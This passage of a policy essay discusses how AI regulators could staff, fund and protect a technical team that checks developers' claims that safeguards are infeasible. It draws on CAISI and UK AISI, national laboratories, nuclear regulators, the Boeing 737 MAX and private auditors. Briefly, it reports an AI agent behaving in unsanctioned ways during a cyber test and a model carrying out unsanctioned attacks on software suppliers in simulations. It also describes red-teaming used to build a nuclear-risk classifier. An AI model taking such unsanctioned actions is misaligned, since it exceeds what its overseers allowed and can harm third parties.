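The Federation of American Scientists' mid-2025 proposal, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, gives a higher estimate. It calls for an expanded CAISI with 80 to 150 technical staff, which would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. If the low budget corresponds to the low staffing figure and the high budget to the high one, the annual cost per technical employee is $840,000 to $1.03 million. At those rates, the feasibility team's 21 specialists would cost $18 million to $22 million a year.

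Much of the difference probably comes from security. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, and anyone who stole them from the agency could run the model without safeguards. The Federation therefore wanted a computing centre that had no connection to outside networks and could resist attacks by foreign governments. It warned that without one the agency could not safely hold developers' weights.

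The centre would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips. On the assumptions above, 128 chips could train the 7-billion-parameter model in about six days, but even 512 would take almost 16 months to train the 70-billion-parameter one. So the Federation's more expensive centre would help with testing developers' own models and running small experiments, but not much with training large models.

The proposal also included emergency warnings for the president, which a feasibility team does not have to provide. The team could avoid most of the set-up cost by sharing an existing secure site. The Federation suggested starting with the Department of Energy's facilities.

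Security also needs continuing work from specialist staff. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute described how it had recently changed the security of its evaluations and what work remained. It had also published a report on an AI agent that behaved in unsanctioned ways during one of the institute's cyber tests.

### Independence as a working condition

Ministers may press a feasibility team to say that a technique is ready because they have promised a strict rule, or that it isn't because they have promised growth. Even an honest team is less useful if outsiders cannot tell whether someone has changed its findings.

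The American centre, CAISI, lost two directors in 2026. The government hired the first in April and dismissed that person within days. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over and left after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 21 July 2026). The Commerce Department confirmed the departure without explaining it (Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the centre while continuing to run NIST.

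In June, between those two changes, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing reviews of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and to share its results within the government.

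The instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This is a serious reason for some secrecy. Attackers could use a detailed review to learn which model best suits their purpose and which safeguard is easiest to break. The developer may need weeks to fix a weakness.

But that reason only supports withholding dangerous details or delaying publication, not pausing all reviews. An agency can usually publish the level of protection it tested, the hours its testers spent and the overall result without revealing the attack method. UK AISI handles similar risks and still publishes. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Outsiders cannot know what UK AISI withholds, so its record shows only that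 a government can publish some findings about new models.

Keeping the agency's tests secret is a particular problem in a feasibility dispute. Judges can look at confidential material, but competitors and independent researchers cannot correct mistakes in a test they have not seen. If the test shows that a safeguard works, keeping the result secret also deprives smaller developers of a useful example.

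In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

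The Associated Press reported in November, in the article carried by ABC News, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously. Critics feared the White House might alter or play down findings to please the industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

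These reports show that a few officials could stop publication and rearrange the chain of command within months, though none shows that anyone changed a technical finding. Whichever side lost a feasibility dispute, whether a developer or a campaign group, could point to those officials' power and call the test political.

Distance from political leaders does not solve the problem by itself, and Britain has moved its institute closer to them. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026, the Cabinet Office took over UK AISI, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services. The same department therefore promotes AI and houses the people who test it. UK AISI has kept publishing since then, but no statute protects it if a future government wants it to stop.

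Written rules would protect the team's independence more than moving it to a separate building. The agency could give the head of the team a fixed term and let only the technical staff sign the technical findings. It could publish a version of each finding by a set date unless a named official orders a delay and gives a reason. Officials who disagree with a finding could attach a reply but could not edit the finding. The minister or agency head would still make the policy decision, and may have good reasons to reject a technically feasible requirement.

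Funding can also put pressure on a technical team. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a five-year authorisation, with a review by Congress's auditors after three years and a separate review of the centre's scientific rigour. The Institute for Progress supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could help NIST. The foundation might pay for fellowships, but a feasibility team should not take money from companies whose claims it judges. Gifts of computing power or model access create the same problem. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from UK AISI, is due to receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab that depended on such credits might hesitate to contradict the companies that supplied them.

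### Hiring from developers

The people who know most about safeguards have usually built them at an AI developer. They know which approaches failed but were never publicly reported as failures, and how long it really takes to change a model. They can tell when an estimate is padded. UK AISI has hired heavily from this group. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led OpenAI's governance team.

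People hired from AI developers may own shares in a former employer, have friends there, or hope to return. They may also share the industry's assumptions about what is practical without noticing. Their bias can favour one company over another, since an engineer who spent years on classifiers at one developer may underrate a rival's method. Former employees usually have to keep trade secrets, so the agency can use their general skill but should use its legal powers to get confidential facts from the developer.

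Recusal, or staying out of a decision, is the usual safeguard. Section 208 of the US criminal code bars federal employees from working on a matter that would directly affect their own financial interests. An engineer with shares in an AI company would normally have to sell them or stay out of work on rules aimed at the industry. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so the agency should settle how to handle them before making a job offer.

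The federal rule on former employers is weaker. For one year after leaving an employer, employees should generally stay out of matters in which that employer is a party if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. This covers an investigation of one named company but ordinarily not a rule for all developers, and most infeasibility claims are made in response to such general rules. An engineer could leave a developer in May, sell the shares, and in June help judge that developer's objection to a general rule. An agency could extend the restriction to these cases by treating each infeasibility claim as a matter in which the company that made it is a party.

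Cooling-off periods restrict the work staff can do after they leave the agency. US law bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year, and permanently bars former employees from representing a company before the government in a specific case they worked on. Neither rule stops an engineer from joining the company and advising it behind the scenes. An agency could go further and require staff to report job talks immediately and to wait six months before joining a developer whose claim they had evaluated. It would probably have to pay them during the wait, and a wait of several years would deter many of the people it most needs.

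Disclosure lets outsiders judge the remaining conflicts. Senior American officials file public financial reports, but many engineers below them file confidential ones or none at all. Members of the EU's scientific panel must be independent of AI providers and publish a declaration of interests. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (September 2026) announced both Leung's move to vice-chair and her new part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. An agency could likewise list each signer's past employers, current shares and outside work beside their signature on a feasibility finding.

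If the agency recused everyone with a connection to any developer, it might have nobody left who had run a large model in production. A mixed team avoids this problem. An engineer from Google can lead the work on an Anthropic claim, and a university researcher can check the result. A former Anthropic employee can answer written questions but does not vote on the finding.

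## Using national laboratories, contractors and auditors

It makes sense for even a well-staffed feasibility team to borrow what it needs only briefly, such as a weapons scientist for six weeks or a supercomputer for one experiment. An agency should be more reluctant to hire outsiders for work that comes up in every dispute, such as restating the objection or reading a developer's test results. If outsiders always do that work, the agency's own staff won't learn to tell a good report from a bad one.

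The table shows what each kind of outside body typically offers, though individual organisations vary a lot.

| Source of help | Expertise | Security clearance | Speed | Cost to the agency | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory | Weapons science and large computers | Common | Months, once an agreement exists | High | May also work with developers |
| Other federally funded research centre | Cybersecurity and defence systems | Common | Months, or over a year for a new centre | High | Depends on its government sponsor |
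| Academy panel | Senior scientists who review evidence but rarely run experiments | Possible | Often a year or more | Moderate | Members' grants, shares and consulting |
| University | New methods and open publication | Rare | Months to years | Low | Developers' grants and free model access |
| Commercial evaluator hired by the agency | Recent practice in attacking models | Some staff | Weeks | Moderate to high | Sells to developers too |
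| Auditor paid by the developer | Knowledge of the developer's product | Varies | Weeks | Low | Wants the developer to hire it again |

An academy panel works well for questions on which researchers have already published a lot, but poorly for jailbreaks, because attacks and defences may both change before the panel reports. A commercial evaluator could test a hosted chatbot within weeks, but it may have no virologist and no clearance to handle classified material.

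### What the national laboratories have done

The US Energy Department's 17 national laboratories include those that design nuclear weapons. AI developers usually have more information than the government, but in this field the situation is partly reversed, because the government knows which questions are dangerous and developers mostly don't.

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a low enough level of secrecy to share it with the company. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, which it announced on 21 August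 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

The NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic could not hand over its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic wrote these prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop, from the NNSA's examples, and the NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

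These figures are limited evidence of how well the classifier works. If every error was a missed harmful prompt, about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2), which leaves about 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless nuclear conversations would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. The prompts were also clear examples of each kind, so the results don't show how well the classifier detects disguised requests.

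Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of real traffic, where it flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

This classifier is still useful as a demonstration. It shows that such a safeguard can be built despite secrecy rules, and Anthropic offered to share the approach with other developers. But the NNSA helped build the classifier and has some interest in its success, so an agency that wants an independent measurement should ask a laboratory that had no part in the design.

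National laboratories also study what models can do. In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a study of how much GPT-4o could help people with practical tasks in a biology laboratory. An agency can use such a study to judge how much a safeguard matters, but not whether it works.

### Proposals for federally funded research centres

A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) is a US laboratory that a university, company or non-profit runs for a government sponsor. The sponsor provides long-term funding and limits the work the centre may do for others. Most US national laboratories are FFRDCs.

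In June 2026 an executive order told security agencies to build a secret test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would set the threshold and decide which models exceed it. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that nobody outside the process could catch an error. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) as independent assessors, while the government keeps the final decision. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money.

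These centres do depend on government money. The NSA sponsors the computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors the other two. A centre that told the NSA its threshold was wrong would therefore be contradicting its sponsor or a part of its sponsor. An agency could reduce this problem in a feasibility dispute by using a centre whose sponsor has no stake in the rule. The proposal also covers only the measurement of dangerous abilities, so the assessors would need further instructions before judging safeguards.

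The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), mainly to give the Commerce Department the technical expertise it needs for its work on AI. One reason for choosing an FFRDC is that federal hiring and pay rules make it hard for the department to recruit such experts directly. According to the proposal, AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the usual federal cap, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. The laboratory would study how to evaluate models, look for security weaknesses, and advise on standards and export controls.

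A small version with dozens of researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is about $186,000 a person, well under half the cost per CAISI employee implied by the Institute for Progress's figures. An AI laboratory that paid competitive salaries would probably cost far more than the comparison suggests.

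Setting up a new laboratory would also take time. The Commerce Department announced its plan for its existing cybersecurity FFRDC (federally funded research and development center) in April 2013 and awarded the contract 17 months later. A new laboratory would therefore come too late to help with a rule due next year, but it could help with the following rule.

Federal rules let a department create an FFRDC only if existing bodies cannot meet the need and the department has enough expertise to evaluate the new centre's work. The Federation suggests that CAISI provide this oversight. The expertise requirement is sensible, but it means a government can't use an FFRDC to avoid hiring its own experts.

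### How nuclear regulators check operators' claims

Nuclear regulators, like AI agencies, oversee companies that know their own technology best. Several countries deal with this problem through a technical support organisation, a permanent body of experts that checks operators' safety claims for the regulator. The operator submits its calculations and test results. The experts look for gaps, often run their own simulations, and send the regulator an opinion, which it can accept or reject.

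In Germany the main body of this kind is GRS, a non-profit company founded in 1977. The federal government and the technical inspection associations each own about 46% of GRS, and two states own the rest. GRS writes its own software for simulating reactor accidents, so it does not have to rely on an operator's model. Its ownership is a possible weakness, because the inspection associations also earn money from checking nuclear plants.

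France's equivalent, IRSN, had about 1,700 staff, while the regulator it advised, ASN, had about 500. The outcome of one of their joint reviews depended on whether inspections were feasible. In 2015 ASN announced that parts of the steel vessel for a new reactor at Flamanville contained too much carbon, which can make steel brittle. The manufacturer, Areva, tested similar parts and argued that the vessel was strong enough. Specialists from IRSN and ASN examined the evidence, and in 2017 ASN accepted the vessel on condition that the operator, EDF, inspect the affected parts throughout the reactor's life. Nobody had shown that such inspections were possible on the lid, so ASN told EDF to replace it by the end of 2024. The reactor then fell behind schedule, and ASN let EDF postpone the replacement to the first refuelling shutdown.

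ASN used a feasibility finding to decide that one part had to be inspected and the other replaced. An AI agency could similarly accept monitoring where it has been shown to work and require filtered training data where it hasn't.

On 1 January 2025 France merged most of IRSN into the regulator, which became ASNR. The government wanted quicker decisions as it prepared to build more reactors. Staff and many outside experts feared that managers who wanted a decision would pressure the people assessing the evidence, and that the public would no longer see when those two groups disagreed. Parliament had rejected an earlier version of the merger in 2023. The final law requires ASNR to separate, in each case, the person responsible for the expert assessment from the person who prepares the decision.

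It is too early to tell whether the merger has harmed the quality of the advice. A separate body can disagree with the regulator in public, but one inside the regulator may better understand what the decision requires. Under either arrangement, the same experts see an operator's claims year after year and remember which ones proved wrong, which an agency can't get from a series of short contracts. UK AISI already resembles a technical support organisation in some ways, since it tests models and has no regulatory powers, but no regulator has to consult it.

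### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a faulty reading from a single sensor led MCAS, an automatic control system, to push the nose down repeatedly.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied heavily on Boeing's engineers when it approved the 737 MAX. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf while the manufacturer still pays them. This saves the agency from employing a specialist in every part of an aircraft. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 plans for showing that the MAX met the rules, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

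By then FAA staff could no longer judge some of what Boeing told them. Boeing had first said MCAS would act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but in 2016 it extended the system to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. According to the inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not. A panel of experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's planned checks were adequate.

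The House transportation committee's own investigation, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to an MCAS fault within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds, and Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did work on the FAA's behalf, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure.

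The committee also described a dispute over rudder cables that debris from a broken engine might cut. FAA specialists wanted better protection. Boeing objected, and FAA managers agreed that a change was impractical so late in the programme. The agency thus accepted a claim of infeasibility against the advice of its own experts. Technical staff are of little use if managers can set aside their findings without giving technical reasons.

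Some official reviews blamed delegation, but a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and recommended improving delegation instead of ending it. Delegating too little could also be a mistake, since an FAA that tried to check every part itself might have missed MCAS among thousands of routine matters.

Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual engineers whom a large manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf, and must assign them advisers from its own staff. Supervisors who interfere with those engineers face fines. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can steer the aircraft without the pilot's command, and the FAA must check their assumptions about how pilots will react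 before it delegates decisions on critical new features. Congress also authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep specialists. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing's new structure was better but still left room for retaliation against the engineers.

The history of MCAS suggests two conditions for testing an AI safeguard on an agency's behalf. The developer should have to report every later change to the safeguard or the model, including changes it considers minor. The tester should send its results directly to the agency, not through the developer.

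### Private auditors

AI developers will soon have more private auditors, whether or not agencies use them. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who develops audits, collects the evidence and judges it in nine industries, to work out which jobs suit private auditors. Public bodies tended to do more where the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. For radio devices, where tests are numerous and fairly standard, private firms did most of the work and the government mainly judged the auditors.

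For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public supervision, private firms could handle most governance and security audits, as well as tests that need only ordinary access. Large jurisdictions such as the US and the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this.

The study describes how industries divide the work but doesn't measure whether the division succeeds. It rates aviation as an industry where public bodies are heavily involved at every step, which is hard to reconcile with the FAA's delegation of 79 of 91 plans. Still, the recommendation makes sense for feasibility disputes. Testing data filtering or resistance to harmful retraining requires access to the model's weights or training data, and a government body with the necessary security is probably the safer place for them.

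In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (January 2026) make the case for private auditors, arguing that governments alone may lack the expertise, capacity and agility to check the leading developers. They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the researchers say that neither of the top two levels is possible yet. An auditor today might therefore confirm that a developer's experiment failed, but couldn't rule out that the developer had hidden another that succeeded. Several of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI models and might gain from more auditing.

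The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, would create such a system by having the Commerce Department license independent verification organisations. Each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The bill went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

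Infeasibility claims would probably arise when a verifier recommended a correction. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do, and the verifier would have seven days to say whether that was enough. In a week, the verifier could spot a weak excuse but could not build and test a safeguard that the developer calls impossible. Under the bill, the verifier would also be judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a different test from technical feasibility.

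Supporters expect private verifiers to be faster and better staffed than a government office. The Foundation for American Innovation cites the industry's specialists, greater capacity and competitive incentives. Andrew Freedman, who runs the advocacy group Fathom, argues that detailed rules can't keep up with the technology and that competing verifiers could. Private verifiers are also attractive because they are further from politics than CAISI, which officials quickly stopped from publishing its reviews. But under the bill, the official who grants a verifier's licence can also revoke it, which limits that distance.

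### When the audited company pays

The main objection is that the developer would choose and pay the verifier. A verifier known for unfavorable findings may lose customers to a more lenient one, even if nobody asks it to change a report.

The best evidence on this comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and three other economists published in 2013. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made most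 of these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. Chimney readings are also easier to repeat than tests of an AI model that its developer keeps updating.

The FRONTIER Act deals with part of the problem. It separately requires large developers to hire an auditor each year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to the Commerce Department. It also protects these verifiers from almost all lawsuits over disasters, which removes one reason to be careful, though a verifier could lose its licence if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful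 step but thinks it lacks truly independent verification. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

The White House has set dates under a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies agreed to hire external auditors, form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

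The companies have set no deadline for the audits. The auditors may start before the standards exist, and the companies will apparently write the standards themselves. In a dispute over feasibility, such an audit could show which safeguards a company uses and whether they work as described. It would not show whether the company could do better, because nobody has asked the auditors to assess that.

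An agency can copy much of the Gujarat audit design. It could charge developers a fee, pay auditors from the resulting fund and assign them at random from a list of qualified firms. Because few firms are qualified, random assignment may sometimes pick an auditor that already works for the developer or its main rival, so the agency would have to exclude those firms first.

### What the agency must keep

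The agency's own staff should write the question that a contractor answers, because small changes in wording can determine the result. They should also obtain the contractor's prompts, code and full records, and be able to repeat the tests. Repeating a random sample is often enough. Ten repeats will expose at least one error 89% of the time if the contractor has misreported a fifth of its results (1 − 0.8^10), but only 18% of the time if it has misreported one in fifty. The agency should therefore always repeat the few tests on which its decision depends.

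Someone in the agency also has to be able to reject a report, as OSHA's officials did in the vinyl chloride case, early enough that the agency isn't bound by the contractor's deadline. The FAA's specialists on the rudder cables knew enough to object but lacked the authority.

A minimum team might have three engineers, two security testers, a cost engineer, a lawyer and a manager. At least one of the engineers should have built a safeguard recently. The contract should let the agency's staff work alongside the contractor's. At the Institute for Progress's rates, these eight people would cost about $3.6 million a year, a third of the cost of the full 24-person team. Any large outside contract would be an additional cost.

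## Getting data, and giving developers reasons to report honestly

An agency's testers can attack a hosted chatbot from outside, but for most other evidence the agency needs the developer's records. It has to know which records to request, and it needs either the developer's consent or the legal power to get them. A developer may also shape its answers to influence how strict the rule will be.

### What to ask for

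Different records help with different objections, so an agency that has restated the claim carefully can keep its request short.

| Record | Objection it helps to check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model with the safeguard and without it | The technique does not work well enough, or makes the model less useful | The developer may supply a version that customers never use |
| Computing power used for training and for answering requests | The technique is too expensive | The figures may come from a hurried first attempt |
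| Logs of blocked requests | The safeguard blocks too many harmless requests | The developer decides which requests were harmless |
| Engineering time for each task | The technique costs too much for small firms, or cannot be ready in time | Staff may estimate it from memory |
| Internal tests of rejected alternatives | No method exists | The developer may hand over only the failures |
| Dated plans | The technique cannot be ready in time | The developer may have written them after the rule was proposed |

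The agency needs the model both with and without the safeguard, because only a direct comparison shows what the safeguard changes. Developers often have an unprotected version already. Kwon and Casper note that companies use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for internal research.

To check the rate of false positives, the agency should ask the developer for the blocked requests, with customers' names removed, as well as the percentage it reports. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests in a day and blocks 80,000. The agency's specialists read 400 of the blocked requests, chosen at random, and judge 250 of them (62.5%) harmless. This implies that the safeguard blocked about 50,000 harmless requests, or 0.5% of all requests that day. The margin of error is only about 0.04 percentage points either way.

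Staff impressions are a poor measure of engineering time. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. The first figure is for individual work and the second is for the company's overall progress, but a regulator who had only the polls could easily have mistaken the first for the second. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its sample size and the framing of its questions. Project records are better evidence, because they show when work on a safeguard began, how many people worked on it and when it reached customers.

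A developer that tried six designs can hand over truthful records of only the four that failed. The agency should therefore ask for a list of every experiment on the technique in a given period and choose which ones to read. It can compare the list with the log of computing power and ask about any large run that appears only in the log.

### Voluntary access

Government bodies can usually get access most quickly by making an agreement with the developer. UK AISI and its American counterpart test unreleased models this way, and private evaluators have had even greater access inside the companies. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally.

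METR then spent eleven weeks studying how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

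METR could compare Anthropic's public risk report with a private version. The public version, from August 2026, put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and that Anthropic added that a higher figure seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An infeasibility claim could contain a similar gap, for example if a developer estimates a range internally but quotes only the top of it in its letter to the regulator.

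However, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and before publication it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the existence of the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. An agency would need more than such a disclosure, because a court may ask to see the evidence.

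When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it also acknowledged that it had to assume many of the company's claims were made in good faith. It did not expect its methods to work against a developer that tried to game the review.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR staff the kind of access its own employees have (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The following month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei listed embedded evaluators among five elements of possible legislation. He had earlier compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

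SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a meaningful check on the company, partly because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. A bank can't remove its supervisors this way. A law could fix the problem by giving evaluators a right to keep their access, or by making them government staff.

In disputes over feasibility, the main advantage of embedded evaluators would probably be that they can see the safety team's experiments succeed or fail before there is a rule to argue about. An evaluator who arrives after the developer has objected to a rule sees only what the developer kept. The agency would have to rotate its embedded staff, though, so that they did not adopt the team's assumptions.

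### Powers to demand information

The EU AI Office has had strong powers over developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It usually starts with informal technical dialogues, which the European Commission calls its tool of first choice. If these are not enough, the Commission can use two articles of the AI Act.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline, according to the Commission's *Article 91* page. A developer remains responsible for incomplete or misleading answers even if its lawyers supplied them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request alone, as The Next Web's *The EU can now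 inspect AI models* explains.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission may request access through the developer's usual software interface or by other technical means, including source code.

These powers exist to check compliance with the current Act. A developer that defends a weak safeguard by saying nothing better is feasible can expect a demand for proof. It is less clear that the Commission could use Article 91 solely to gather evidence for a future rule. Staffing may matter more in practice. The think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

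California and New York require much less. Large developers must send them quarterly risk summaries, which cover only the internal use of models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. An agency would learn from these reports that something had gone wrong, but not which safeguards the developer had tried and rejected.

American agencies with subpoena power can order a company to hand over documents or testify. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts generally enforce such an order if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is specific enough and the information is reasonably relevant. An agency can use a subpoena to get internal emails that developers would be unlikely to volunteer. But a subpoena normally covers only material that already exists, so a developer that never measured the cost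 of a safeguard has nothing to hand over. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA require carmakers to run tests as well as keep records, and an AI agency would need a similar power to require tests from developers.

Kwon and Casper point out that a power to request information is of little use to regulators who don't know what to request or from whom. A whistleblower can help by telling them, for example, that the company's account left out a cheaper classifier that had passed its internal tests. California protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, while New York's law has no equivalent. Even in California, an engineer who reports an inflated cost estimate may not qualify, since the estimate is not obviously a danger to the public. The agency should treat a whistleblower's report mainly as a lead to documents it can demand.

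### Trade secrets and secure handling

Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish. An agency needs this information to check a claim about cost, but a developer can show it to a regulator without showing it to rivals. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the AI Act for failing to distinguish clearly between these two kinds of disclosure. But Article 78 of the Act, as published by Mishcon de Reya, does require authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only data that is strictly necessary.

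An agency should decide what it will publish before it collects data, since a careless promise of secrecy can bind it later. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that when the government breaks an explicit promise of confidentiality, it may have taken the company's property and owe compensation. Under the Clean Air Act, carmakers can keep their methods confidential, but not their emissions data. An agency could similarly publish how much protection an AI safeguard provides and what share of harmless requests it blocks, while keeping the design secret.

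Handling sensitive data securely requires some tedious habits. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, uses codenames for unreleased models, and lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see the model's answers. It also tells staff not to confirm that they lack access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what they do have access to. Even so, in March 2026 someone stole a key that METR used to access public models, and in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

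The agency can reduce the risk by leaving the weights and raw logs on the developer's machines, running its own test code there and taking only the results. The developer could then tamper with the test, so the agency should repeat part of the test on the product that customers use.

### Why a developer may shade its answers

Developers may get a weaker rule if they report a high cost, and if they show that a technique works, the agency may make it compulsory. Economists call this second problem the ratchet effect, and it can influence what companies choose to invent as well as what they report.

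Dennis Yao's *Strategic Responses to Automobile Emissions Control* (1988) models the regulation of American car emissions. The regulator does not know how hard further cuts would be, so it judges this from what the industry has achieved and sets the next standard accordingly. This gives companies a reason to hold back research, so that further cuts look difficult.

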